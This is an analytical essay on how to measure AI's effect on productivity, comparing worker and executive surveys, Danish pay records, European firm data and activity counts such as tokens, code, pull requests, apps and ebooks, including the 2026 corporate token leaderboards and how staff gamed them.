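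Another approach is to ask what people would give up to keep the tools. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence of the tools' value, because it had to estimate the salaries, the answers varied enormously, and employers get most of the benefit of a more productive employee. As a stricter test, it suggests that researchers ask employers the same question in future surveys and actually take the tools away from some staff for a month.

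## Worker and executive surveys checked against company and wage records

Surveys can cover whole countries, while a trial covers one task or a handful of firms, and researchers can repeat surveys every few months as the tools improve. But workers and managers have to estimate how last week or last year would have gone without AI, which they never saw. Pay records and company accounts don't depend on anyone's memory, but they show what changed, not why. Researchers therefore have to separate the effect of AI from other differences between those who use it and those who don't.

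### Hours that workers say they save

Each quarter since late 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, have estimated how much time AI saves American workers by asking users how many more hours the previous week's work would have taken without it and counting everyone else as saving nothing. By this measure, AI saved 1.4% of all working hours in the last quarter of 2024, 2.0% a year later and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

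Most of that growth seems to come from new users. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts the share of employed adults who had used AI for work in the past week at 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. If users work about as many hours as other people, the average user saved 5.5% of their time, hardly more than the 5.4% reported in late 2024. Better tools may still have helped the early users, because newer users probably use AI less and pull down the average. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that workers use AI in many occupations and tasks, but that in most of them fewer than half of the workers do, which leaves plenty of room for more users.

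The workers' answers pass a basic check. They used AI in 6.3% of their hours and said they would have needed another 2.2% without it. By that account, work that would have taken 8.5 of every 100 hours took 6.3, or 26% less time. That is only a little more than most randomised trials have found.

In their 2025 article for the St. Louis Fed, Bick, Blandin and Deming converted the time saved in 2024 into a 1.1% increase in productivity for the whole workforce. The same conversion now gives about 1.7%. That is a rise of 0.6 points in a year and a half, or 0.4 points a year, which would add noticeably to national productivity growth. The conversion assumes that workers turn the saved hours into output, which the Korean workers in Suh and Oh's survey mostly did not do.

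The series also cannot distinguish between large time savings. Its answer options run from less than one additional hour to more than four, so a worker who saves five hours a week gives the same answer as one who saves 20. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) found that the 9% of workers who said AI saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. They surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026, about 20,000 of whom had jobs. Of those workers, 55% did not use AI regularly.

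Lazer and colleagues also report that 8% of workers accounted for half of the saved hours. Each of those workers saved at least eight hours a week, so the average across all workers must be at least 1.3 hours, or 3.2% of a 40-hour week. Bick and colleagues found 2.2% at about the same time. Some of the difference probably comes from the answer options and some from the samples. Lazer and colleagues recruited people online without random sampling, and keen computer users may be more likely to join such a panel.

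Because one worker in eleven accounts for so much of the total, its accuracy depends heavily on those workers' estimates of the time they save. Saving eight hours a week means doing six days' work in five. If these heaviest users save only half of what they claim, the total for the whole workforce falls by more than a quarter.

### How technical workers answer

METR tried harder than most to check whether its respondents were right. Its 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, who reported median gains of 3x in speed and 1.4x to 2x in value, asked about value in three ways. It asked how many months a person would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of that person without AI the team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Someone who would have needed two months should answer "half"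 to the third question, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the two sets of answers. People evidently find these questions hard, and a forecaster should not put much weight on whether a survey reports 1.4x or 2x.

METR's sample leaned towards people who like AI. It recruited through the code-hosting site GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and half of participants regularly used Claude Code. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR's best guess is that they knew about its 2025 trial, in which programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and so answered more realistically. They may also have overcorrected, or done work that AI helps with less.

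METR reviewed seven respondents who claimed a tenfold gain in value and couldn't confirm the gain for any of them. Two had published work that didn't support their claims. METR doubted two others because their descriptions didn't fit what it thought agents could do. A fifth did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this person had gained speed or volume rather than value. The last two gave too little information.

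The respondents estimated their uplift in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and they expected 2.5x by March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what the programmers in METR's trial believed at the time, but measured times showed they were wrong. The gap between surveys and trials is a poor measure of how much people exaggerate, because most of the relevant trials tested tools from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys asked about newer ones.

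### What executives report

Executives see sales and headcount, so they should know more than their staff about whether the time AI saves benefits customers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) first reported that over 80% of firms had seen no effect from AI on employment or productivity in three years. In the revised version, nine in ten executives report no effect, and People Matters gives the share for productivity alone as 89%.

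*Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026) reports that the survey defined productivity as sales volume per employee. By that definition, an executive whose staff write reports in half the time would be right to answer "no effect" if sales and headcount had not changed. Executives tend to be more upbeat in public, and they have more reason to impress investors than to impress a central bank's researchers. Rogelberg cites a Financial Times analysis in which 374 companies in the S&P 500 mentioned AI on earnings calls, and most of them called its effects entirely positive.

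That nine in ten reported no gain is good evidence that most firms have not had a large one, because few executives would miss a 10% rise in sales per employee. It is weak evidence against a small gain, because sales per employee go up and down by several percent for ordinary reasons, and nobody would notice a half-percent gain among those changes. Many firms had also used AI for only part of the three years. Hazan notes that the share of surveyed firms using it rose from 61% to 71% between early 2025 and early 2026. Use can also be very light, and the executives themselves averaged 1.5 hours a week.

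The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is less than half a point a year. About half of that gain would come from having fewer staff, because they expect output to rise by 0.8% and employment to fall by 0.7%. The employees Yotzov and colleagues surveyed instead expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

Other surveys give very different figures for how many firms use AI. The Census Bureau found that fewer than 19% of American establishments had adopted it (Fortune, 2026), whereas NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* gives roughly 70% of firms in the four countries that Yotzov and colleagues covered. An establishment is a single workplace, and a survey that counts every small shop as much as a bank's headquarters will show lower adoption. The surveys may also differ in their questions and samples. Multiplying the gain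 per adopting firm by the share of firms that adopt gives a total almost four times as large with the 70% figure as with the 19% figure, so the gain and the share should come from the same survey.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 American finance chiefs, who said on average that AI had raised labour productivity at their firm by 1.8% in 2025. They were also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and those answers implied a smaller gain in revenue per employee, about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. For example, a finance chief who said that AI raised productivity by 1.8%, raised revenue by 0.6% and left headcount unchanged would be reporting only a 0.6% rise in revenue per employee.

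Baslandze and colleagues think the missing revenue is probably on its way, and that firms have improved quality in ways they can't yet charge for. That may be right, and the executives expected the revenue-based gains to roughly double in 2026. The executives may instead have been thinking of hours saved, some of which never lead to a sale. Competition could also force a firm to pass its savings on to customers as lower prices, and then revenue would understate the gain.

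Both figures rest on the same people's opinions of what AI caused, so comparing them can reveal inconsistency but can't show which is true. Baslandze and colleagues found that finance chiefs' forecasts of their companies' sales growth were close to the actual results. This shows that they know their revenue, but not that they can tell how much of it came from AI.

### Danish pay records

Danish government records allow a stricter test. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, invited 115,000 workers to a survey in late 2024 and received about 25,000 complete responses. The workers came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 occupations in which chatbots are especially useful, including software development, marketing, law and teaching. They linked each person's answers to monthly government records of their pay, hours and occupation.

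Chatbot users earned more than similar people in the same occupation who neither used chatbots nor had an employer who encouraged it. The difference was about 9% for users whose employers encouraged chatbot use and 4% for other users. But Humlum and Vestergaard found that the same people already earned more in the years before ChatGPT. This is a selection effect, since workers who were already doing well were more likely to use chatbots. A researcher with only one year of data might have concluded that AI raises pay.

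Humlum and Vestergaard removed the existing pay gap between users and non-users with difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's pay changed. If users earned 9% more in November 2022 and still earn 9% more two years later, the estimated effect is zero. The method assumes that without AI the two groups' pay would have moved in parallel. To test this, they checked the trends before ChatGPT and adjusted for a slight difference. They also reran the analysis using only differences in employers' chatbot policies, which an individual worker doesn't choose. Firms' age, size and productivity explained almost none of the variation in those policies.

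The estimated effect of chatbots on earnings and recorded hours was almost exactly zero, and effects larger than 2% were ruled out. It was also zero for people who used chatbots every day and for people who said they saved more than an hour a day. Workers' own answers matched this, with 97.7% of users saying that chatbots had not changed their earnings.

This is strong evidence about pay but not about output, because Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022 and couldn't measure firms' productivity. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), put the average time saving at 3% and found that little of it reached wages. If a 3% saving raised output by 3% and employers passed on half of that, pay would rise by 1.5%, which the study could not distinguish from zero. The lack of a detectable effect on pay is therefore compatible with a productivity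 gain about as large as the workers reported. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that daily users have become twice as valuable, though employers might have kept the whole gain for two years.

Among the users, 85% said they had moved some of the saved time to other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the tasks that AI had sped up, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. These results are more encouraging than the Korean ones, if workers are candid about their breaks. However, some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. Reviewing AI output and checking that its use complies with the rules made up 35% of the new AI-related work. Many teachers mentioned detecting homework written by AI, and 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of chatbots. When students save time with AI, they can create work for teachers who don't use it, and a survey of users would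 miss that work.

The 2026 version of the study kept the conclusion of the 2025 version it replaced, although the earlier version had claimed to rule out effects above 1%. It also found one change in the records. Users were more likely than non-users to have moved to a new occupation since ChatGPT came out, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. People often get a raise when they change jobs, and AI may not have caused the moves, since people new to a job have more reason to ask a chatbot for help. Humlum and Vestergaard think that AI could raise average earnings this way if more people move. Their records stop in December 2024, before most workers had access to AI agents, so a null result for the chatbots of 2024 is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026.

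### European company accounts

Company accounts point to a larger gain. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro and colleagues, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, covers more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the EU and the US. It estimates that adopting AI raises a European firm's labour productivity by 4%, with no loss of jobs in the short run.

Comparing adopters with other firms would have the same problem as the Danish pay premium, since better-run firms may adopt AI first. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, as McElheran and colleagues did for American factories. They matched each European firm with similar American firms and used the American firms' adoption rate as a stand-in for the European firm's incentive to adopt AI because of its usefulness. A European manager's talent doesn't affect how many similar American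 firms use AI, so this method removes that talent from the estimate.

The method assumes that American adoption is related to a European firm's productivity only through that firm's own use of AI. If the kinds of business where Americans adopt AI quickly were also growing faster in Europe for another reason, such as cheaper cloud computing, the method would wrongly attribute that growth to AI. Instrumental-variable estimates can be extreme when such assumptions are slightly wrong, and the 44% loss estimated for American factories may be an example. A gain of 4% is at least plausible. The European firms also gained more when they invested in software, data and training, as the J-curve explanation would predict.

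Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the 4% gain to capital deepening, meaning that each worker had more equipment and software. If capital earns 40% of income, 10% more capital per hour would explain the whole gain without any rise in total factor productivity (TFP). This still counts as growth in a GDP forecast, but someone has to pay for the extra capital.

The 4% is also a one-off rise in productivity at the firms that adopt AI, not a yearly rate for the whole economy. If those firms produce half of all output, economy-wide productivity rises by 2% in total. The gains were concentrated in medium and large firms, which also adopt AI more often. Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real* gives adoption rates of 45% for large firms and 24% for small ones.

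A 4% gain is hard to reconcile with surveys in which nine in ten executives notice no effect. Some executives could miss 4% spread over several years, especially if they attribute it to new software. But the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect a gain of only 1.4% over the next three years, even with better tools. Industry-level evidence doesn't settle the matter. Deming, Fuchs-Schündeln and Jessen (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, find that industries with more AI have had faster productivity growth in recent years, but also that AI adoption goes with particular ways of managing staff, which could raise productivity by themselves. Until someone repeats the European result with another method, 4% is better treated as the upper end of a range for adopting firms than as the middle.

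### Why fewer junior jobs are not a productivity gain

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, documented a sharp fall since 2022 in the employment of early-career Americans in occupations exposed to AI. This doesn't prove that AI now does the work juniors did, because employment is an input and productivity also depends on output.

Suppose an accounting firm has eight experienced staff who each add $100 of value an hour and two juniors who each add $40. If the firm lets the juniors go and nobody takes over their work, average output per hour rises 14%, from $88 to $100. The remaining staff work exactly as before, and the firm produces 9% less.

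Now suppose AI lets the eight experienced staff also do the juniors' work, so the firm still produces $880 an hour. Output per hour worked rises 25%, to $110. Only $10 of that $22 rise is a gain from AI, because these eight people would have averaged $100 without it. The other $12 comes from removing the less productive workers from the average. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' TFP figures allow for changes in workers' experience, so they should exclude most of this effect, but its headline figure for output per hour does not.

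Junior staff are also partly an investment, since senior colleagues spend hours teaching them. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves those hours and will look more productive until it runs short of experienced people. This is the J-curve in reverse, because the firm has cut an investment that never appeared in the accounts.

AI may not have caused the fall. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, where the share of early-career workers in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points from a starting level of about 8%. But the decline was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and their estimates rule out an effect of more than a third of a point at those workplaces. Since about 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, adoption explains at most about 0.14 points of the Danish decline, or less than a quarter.

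AI could still be reducing young people's employment without having raised anyone's productivity. A firm may stop hiring juniors because its managers expect AI to replace them, whether or not anybody there uses it yet. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that their comparison would miss this. The American finance chiefs expected AI to cut total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, with cuts at large firms and modest growth at small ones.

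### How far to discount a self-report

Two of these surveys asked the same people for a headline figure and a stricter one. Finance chiefs perceived a gain of 1.8%, but the gain calculated from revenue was between about a fifth and just under a half of that. METR's technical workers reported a median speed of 3x, which is a gain of 200%, but gains in value of only 40% to 100%, or between a fifth and a half as much. The two ranges are surprisingly similar given how little the groups have in common. As a rule of thumb, a forecaster who has only a headline claim about speed or productivity could reduce it to between a fifth and a half of its size.

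The rule gives an output gain of 0.4% to 1.1% when applied to the 2.2% of hours that Bick and colleagues estimate, and 0.6% to 1.6% when applied to the minimum of 3.2% implied by the survey of Lazer and colleagues. Spread over the three and a half years between ChatGPT's release and the surveys, the full range of 0.4% to 1.6% is roughly 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points a year.

An optimist can object that heavy users' savings are growing and that neither survey measures improvements in quality. A sceptic can object that the discount corrects only for what people were asked. It doesn't correct for mistaken beliefs, which would inflate both the headline figure and the stricter answer, or for time that colleagues lose. People can even believe they saved time when they lost it, as METR's programmers did in 2025, but a study of 16 people using old tools is not enough to set a general discount.

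Better questions would reduce the need for one:

| Common wording | Better wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How much more productive does AI make you? | How many more hours would last week's work have taken without AI? | Last week is easier to remember, and hours have a clear meaning |
| A top answer of "more than four hours" | A blank for any number of hours | A few heavy users account for most of the time saved |
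| How much faster do you work with AI? | How long would equally valuable work have taken without AI? | People may do some tasks only because AI made them cheap |
| Has AI raised productivity at your firm? | By how much has AI changed revenue, and by how much headcount? | Researchers can calculate the gain themselves |
| Does your firm use AI? | How many staff used it last week, and for how many hours? | "Use" can mean one subscription |

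It also helps to ask what people did with the time they saved, and to survey someone other than the user. METR recommends surveying managers or people who study productivity inside a company, since they may give less biased answers about the value of employees' work. METR also wants to question the same people again, to compare the 2.5x they forecast for March 2027 with what they report then. That would show whether their answers are consistent, but checking their accuracy would still require records like the Danish ones.

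## Counts of tokens, code and documents

Computers log every token, line of code and message, so a company can measure its staff's AI use without relying on anyone's memory. Forecasters can get similar counts of new apps, books and public code. These counts are available quickly and are often accurate, but they can be misleading because AI has made it easy to produce more of whatever is being counted.

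### Goodhart's law

Part of the problem is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (Roytburg, 2026, *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*).

Suppose half of a company's engineers use 10 million tokens a month and finish six projects a year, while the other half use 1 million and finish four. The managers conclude that AI makes people productive and tell everyone to use 10 million, expecting the average to rise from five projects to six. But the light users may have finished fewer projects for other reasons, and their easiest way to reach the target is to have an AI agent summarise the same files repeatedly. The company's token use then rises by 82%, but the light users still finish four projects. The managers also lose a useful signal, because everyone now has the same token count.

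A count can become uninformative even when nobody sets a target. A twenty-page report used to take days to write, so its length was rough evidence of the work behind it. Now that a chatbot can produce one in a minute, its length is very weak evidence of effort. This is a bigger problem for forecasters than people gaming the counts, since most people who publish apps and books have no target to meet.

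### The token leaderboards of 2026

In early 2026 several technology companies were ranking staff by the number of tokens they used, a practice that people soon called "tokenmaxxing". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that one employee built Meta's leaderboard independently. Roytburg writes that it covered about 85,000 workers, who used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of roughly 700 million each. The top user used 281 billion. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a Fortune estimate that this would have cost more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens.

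In *The Pulse*, a newsletter issue for software engineers, Gergely Orosz reports that engineers at Meta told him people at the top of the company's AI token leaderboard were producing throwaway work. Shopifreaks' *Meta’s Claudeonomics AI token leaderboard was taken down* (2026) mentions reports that some employees told AI agents to make meaningless code changes. The leaderboard disappeared in April, days after the technology site The Information wrote about it. A Meta spokesperson said the employee who created it had chosen to remove it.

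Amazon's leaderboard, KiroRank, tracked token use on the company's own coding platform. The Financial Times reported in May that some employees ran AI on trivial tasks to climb it. Amazon had told staff that token use would not count in performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching it anyway. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* describes one employee who deliberately raised their ranking after hearing in a performance review that they were not using AI enough.

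Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May, according to the Miami Herald, and a senior vice president asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Amazon said the board had succeeded in encouraging people to try the tools. Employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost, though all of these explanations could be true.

People gamed the counts at the bottom of the rankings as well as the top. A Microsoft engineer told Gergely Orosz that, to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI", they asked AI questions that the documentation already answered and had it build prototypes that they then threw away. At Salesforce, a widget showed engineers the minimum they should spend, which in one week was $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. Some looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. Such incentives can raise the token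 use of thousands of ordinary employees, which distorts a company's total more than a few enthusiasts at the top do.

The bills led some companies to cut back. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and later capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*. Microsoft cancelled Claude Code subscriptions in several product divisions (Fortune, 2026).

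Journalists have documented the waste mainly through anonymous employees, and none of their reports estimates what share of tokens is wasted, which could be 2% or 50%. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, defended heavy use, saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was 5 to 10 times as productive. If that is right, Meta pays twice as much for at least five times the work. But choosing the best engineer creates an extreme selection effect, so the example is little evidence about the other 85,000 people.

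Shopify built a leaderboard in 2025 but avoided most of these problems. It renamed the board a "usage dashboard" and cuts off access when someone's spending suddenly jumps. Its head of engineering also asks the heaviest users what they are building, which discourages people from wasting tokens.

### Tokens and adoption rates

A token count records how much text a model processed, including text it read more than once. If an agent takes 40 steps to fix a bug and re-reads 50,000 tokens of code at each step, it processes 2 million tokens, even if the fix is a single line. A worse agent that needs 80 steps uses twice as many, so token use can rise because a tool is worse. Token use also rises when prices fall. Tokens have become 90% cheaper since 2023, according to Rogelberg, so a company can now buy ten times as many with the same budget.

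The cost per accepted change is a better guide than the token count to whether the tokens were useful. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026), written for DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, lists it among the indicators that companies should add to their existing delivery measures. If a team's token bill doubles and colleagues accept twice as many of its changes, the cost per change is steady and the extra tokens were probably useful. They probably were not if the number of accepted changes stays the same. A forecaster outside the company rarely has this figure, and should prefer spending to token counts, because somebody had to approve the bill.

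An adoption rate measures how many people use a tool, and a single use is often enough to count. When Microsoft gave its engineers Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied who tried it and who kept using it, which they defined as using it on at least five of the first 14 days. Engineers who had used Copilot in their code editor on more than 60 days over the previous three months had 83% higher odds of trying the new tool than those who had not used Copilot in their editor at all, but they were less likely to keep using it.

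The strongest predictor of trying the tool was whether colleagues were using it. If more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had used it in the past two weeks, an engineer's odds of starting in a given week were 216% higher than if none had, which would raise a 5% chance to about 14%. Murphy-Hill and colleagues could not tell whether engineers copied one another or whether similar engineers worked together. Either way, a tool can spread for reasons that have little to do with how well it works, so a forecaster should ask how many people still use it months later, and for how many hours.

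### AI's share of code

Some companies track the fraction of their new code that AI writes. The fraction can rise because AI replaces code that people used to type, or because it adds code that nobody would otherwise have written. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day. If AI writes those 100 lines instead, its share is 100%, and the gain is the time the programmer saves. If the programmer still writes 100 lines and AI adds another 900, its share is 90%, and the gain depends on what the 900 lines are for.

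Staff can raise this number too. The Microsoft engineer who told Gergely Orosz about inflating token counts also used the agent for work they could have done much faster by hand.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that by early 2026 Claude Code had signed more than 5% of all commits (saved batches of changes) in public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. AI's total share is higher, because developers use many other AI tools and often save AI's work under their own names.

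Ankit Jain, a founder quoted in LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn't last long* (2026), suggests measuring the fraction of changes that reach users without a person having to work them out again from scratch. Unlike AI's share of the code, this fraction reflects how much work AI has taken over.

### From lines of code to software that people use

Wordy code raises a line count, and AI tends to write more lines than a person would for the same function. Demirer and colleagues show how much the choice of count matters. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026 and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, separately for autocomplete and for agents that work alongside the developer.

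| What they counted | Autocomplete | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases of finished versions | +10% | +20% |

Developers using agents would appear eight times as productive if judged by lines of code, but only 20% more productive if judged by releases. A company that reports a large rise in code, such as Anthropic's eightfold increase, could therefore be shipping a little more software or a lot more.

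Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would inflate all of these figures. To check, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a software-packaging tool that doesn't use AI. Their commits settled about 23% higher, and some of that may be a real effect of Docker. So busy periods could explain some of the 109% rise in commits associated with agents, but not most of it.

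Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to people becoming the bottleneck. At each stage, developers combine what comes from the stage before with their own effort, such as testing and reviewing, and more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, their model gives this for the next stage, using values they fitted to the autocomplete results:

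multiple at the next stage = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From that, the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files and, after the same calculation for each later stage, 9% more releases. The measured gain was 10%. Even if AI wrote an unlimited amount of code, the formula would predict only 9% more releases. Agents increased releases by 20%, which suggests that they also help with later stages, as Demirer and colleagues argue. Their model is highly simplified, so I would not rely on the exact ceiling, but it shows how lines of code can keep multiplying with almost no effect on finished software.

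Developers can also raise release counts by issuing small updates more often, so Demirer and colleagues checked whether people used the new software. Developers published 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

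I think Demirer and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the additional apps brought users little or no benefit. The share of apps that reached 10 ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but releases had roughly doubled by April 2026. If the share stayed near 14%, more apps found a small audience each month than before. New apps also take time to find users, so usage may be slow to respond, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge. The flat total is still good evidence against a large early gain.

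### Pull requests

A pull request is a better unit than a line of code because a colleague usually has to approve it before the team merges it into the project. Randomised trials found that early Copilot raised the number of completed pull requests by 26%, and the estimate for Microsoft's engineers in 2026 is similar.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues reached the Microsoft figure, 24%, by using 461 days of earlier data to predict what the early users would have merged without the agents. Their study included only engineers who had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout, so it is weak evidence about people who rarely submit code. It also did not measure defects, which can raise the count because each fix takes another pull request. Suppose a team makes 20 changes a month and two need fixes, for a total of 22 pull requests. If the team uses AI to make the same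 20 changes and seven need fixes, the total is 27, a 23% increase with nothing extra delivered. The study does not show that this happened at Microsoft, but Murphy-Hill and colleagues call quality the pressing open question.

Some of the additional pull requests may be Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them easy. In a survey with 609 responses, one Microsoft developer described large changes they "never would have taken on in the past", such as splitting a huge test project into five files. Such work can be valuable, but in a count of pull requests it counts the same as an urgent repair.

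Pull requests are also an unreliable way to compare tools. Microsoft's engineers merged 25% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. Demirer and colleagues found the opposite order on public GitHub, where pull requests rose 145% among people who adopted Claude Code and 21% among those who adopted GitHub's comparable agent. The GitHub products in the two studies are not identical, and Microsoft may have fitted its own tool to the way its engineers work. The results also depend on who chooses each tool and what they use it for.

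Counts may also rise because developers split their work into smaller pieces. Demirer and colleagues say this is unlikely, because the average commit did not get shorter. I find that check weak, because wordy AI code can make a commit longer even if it does less. DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI*, a vendor's newsletter, describes better evidence from a study in which the gains were strongest for pull requests that changed seven or more files. That evidence is not conclusive either, since agents also tend to change more files.

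Reviewers may also have more work. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites team data in which code-review time rose by 441%. If that figure measures reviewers' working time, a team that used to spend two hours a week on reviews would now spend almost 11. If it includes time that code spends waiting for a reviewer, the extra work is smaller but customers wait longer. A forecaster who sees more pull requests should therefore also ask the same team for the share of changes that cause failures, reviewers' hours, and the time from request to delivery.

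### Documents and messages

A count of documents or emails measures what people send but not the time others spend reading it. The 2025 "workslop" survey tried to measure that time, and its respondents estimated that they spent almost two hours dealing with each piece of poor AI-generated work.

The survey that BetterUp ran with Stanford researchers, on time lost to colleagues' careless AI-generated work, is weaker evidence than its popularity suggests. Recipients guessed whether AI had produced the work and estimated the lost time from memory. BetterUp sells workplace coaching, so it has a commercial interest in problems between colleagues. The survey also had no counterfactual for the careless reports people sent each other before ChatGPT. If a bad report wasted two hours of a colleague's time in 2021 and another wastes two hours now, AI has not made things worse. On the other hand, the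 survey may undercount the lost time, because recipients can't report AI errors they failed to notice.

I would use the survey as evidence that the problem is common, but not as an estimate of its cost. A better study would compare how long recipients spend on documents from staff with and without AI access, without telling recipients which group each document came from.

AI can help people produce both worthless and valuable bug reports. Michels and colleagues describe how AI-generated reports took up so much time for the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, that its creator, Daniel Stenberg, ended a programme that had paid people to find flaws for six years. But Stenberg also said that skilled people using AI had found deep vulnerabilities that no earlier tool had caught. The number of reports would have been a poor measure of either the wasted time or the useful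 work. A forecaster would need to know how many reports led to a fix and how long the maintainers spent on the others.

### Books, where more volume probably helped

Readers as a whole probably gained from the growth in new books, even though most of those books attract few readers. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) counted English-language ebooks on Amazon. New releases held steady at about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. Travel grew most, with about nine times as many releases in its busiest month of 2025 as in its busiest month of 2022.

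Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books through AI-detection software. The software detected AI text in almost none of the books from before 2023, and in more than half of those from 2025. They measured quality by the number of ratings a book received, which closely follows sales. Books with AI text received about 61% fewer ratings than others from the same category and month. Much of the gap arises because authors whose earlier books had sold poorly were more likely to use AI. Just over a third of the gap remained when Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author.

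Readers can still gain when average quality falls, because they can choose the better books. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new books (5%) are worth reading. If releases triple and only 2% are worth reading, readers have 60 to choose from. Reimers and Waldfogel found roughly this pattern. The 200 most popular new books in each category each month were no better than before, but the books ranked below them had improved.

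Reimers and Waldfogel estimated the benefit by comparing the value to readers of all new releases with that of the human-written ones alone. By this measure, AI books raised consumer surplus by less than 1% in 2023, just over 3% in 2024 and about 7% in 2025. The 25–50% gain in Imas's review comes from the January version of the same paper and described a possible long-run result, so forecasters should use the newer figure. In a retitled version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, they call the gain modest.

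Researchers disagree about how AI books affect authors. An article by Peter Krass for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy reports a study which concluded that AI books had displaced revenue and top sales ranks through sheer volume. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were active before ChatGPT have published more since. Both findings could be right, because an author can publish more books and earn less from them. Readers' gains would then come partly at the expense of existing authors.

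Even a clear gain for readers would not necessarily raise measured productivity. National accounts record what people spend on books, not the value they get beyond what they paid, and nobody knows how many hours went into the additional 200,000 titles a month.

### What to pair with each count

Some companies now count finished work instead of tokens. Salesforce, for example, has introduced "Agentic Work Units", which record completed tasks. Conaway welcomes this, and it is an improvement, but an agent can complete a task that nobody needed. Goodhart's law also applies to the new unit as soon as managers reward it. The measures in the last column of this table are harder to inflate because they depend on a customer, a reviewer or a budget.

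| Count | What it records | How it inflates | What to pair it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text a model processes, including repeats | Pointless tasks, inefficient agents, cheaper tokens | Cost per accepted change |
| Adoption rate | People who have used a tool | One use counts, and people copy colleagues | Share still using it months later, and hours of use |
| AI's share of code | Fraction of new code from AI | Wordy code, or using AI where typing is faster | Time to delivery, and share of AI code that people rewrite |
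| Lines of code | Amount of code added or changed | Wordy or unnecessary code | Releases, and how many people use them |
| Pull requests | Batches of code submitted or merged | Smaller batches, and repairs to earlier changes | Share of changes that cause failures, and reviewers' hours |
| Documents and messages | Items that people produce or send | Padding, and items nobody asked for | Readers' time, rework, and sales or readership |

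### Volume as an early sign of adoption

The best argument for activity counts is that people have to use a tool before it can help them. DORA's research found that about 30% of software developers trust AI output only a little or not at all. Conaway accepts that a leaderboard can push hesitant staff to experiment and help managers find people with good methods to share, but thinks the harm outweighs the benefit. Jain, the founder in LeadDev's article, thinks companies were right to count tokens while staff were learning the tools but wrong to judge performance by the count. Engineers and their managers seem to have reached a similar view. In LeadDev's 2026 survey, 58% of respondents said their organisation measured AI's impact through token use, and 57% said token use was a poor guide to AI's real value.

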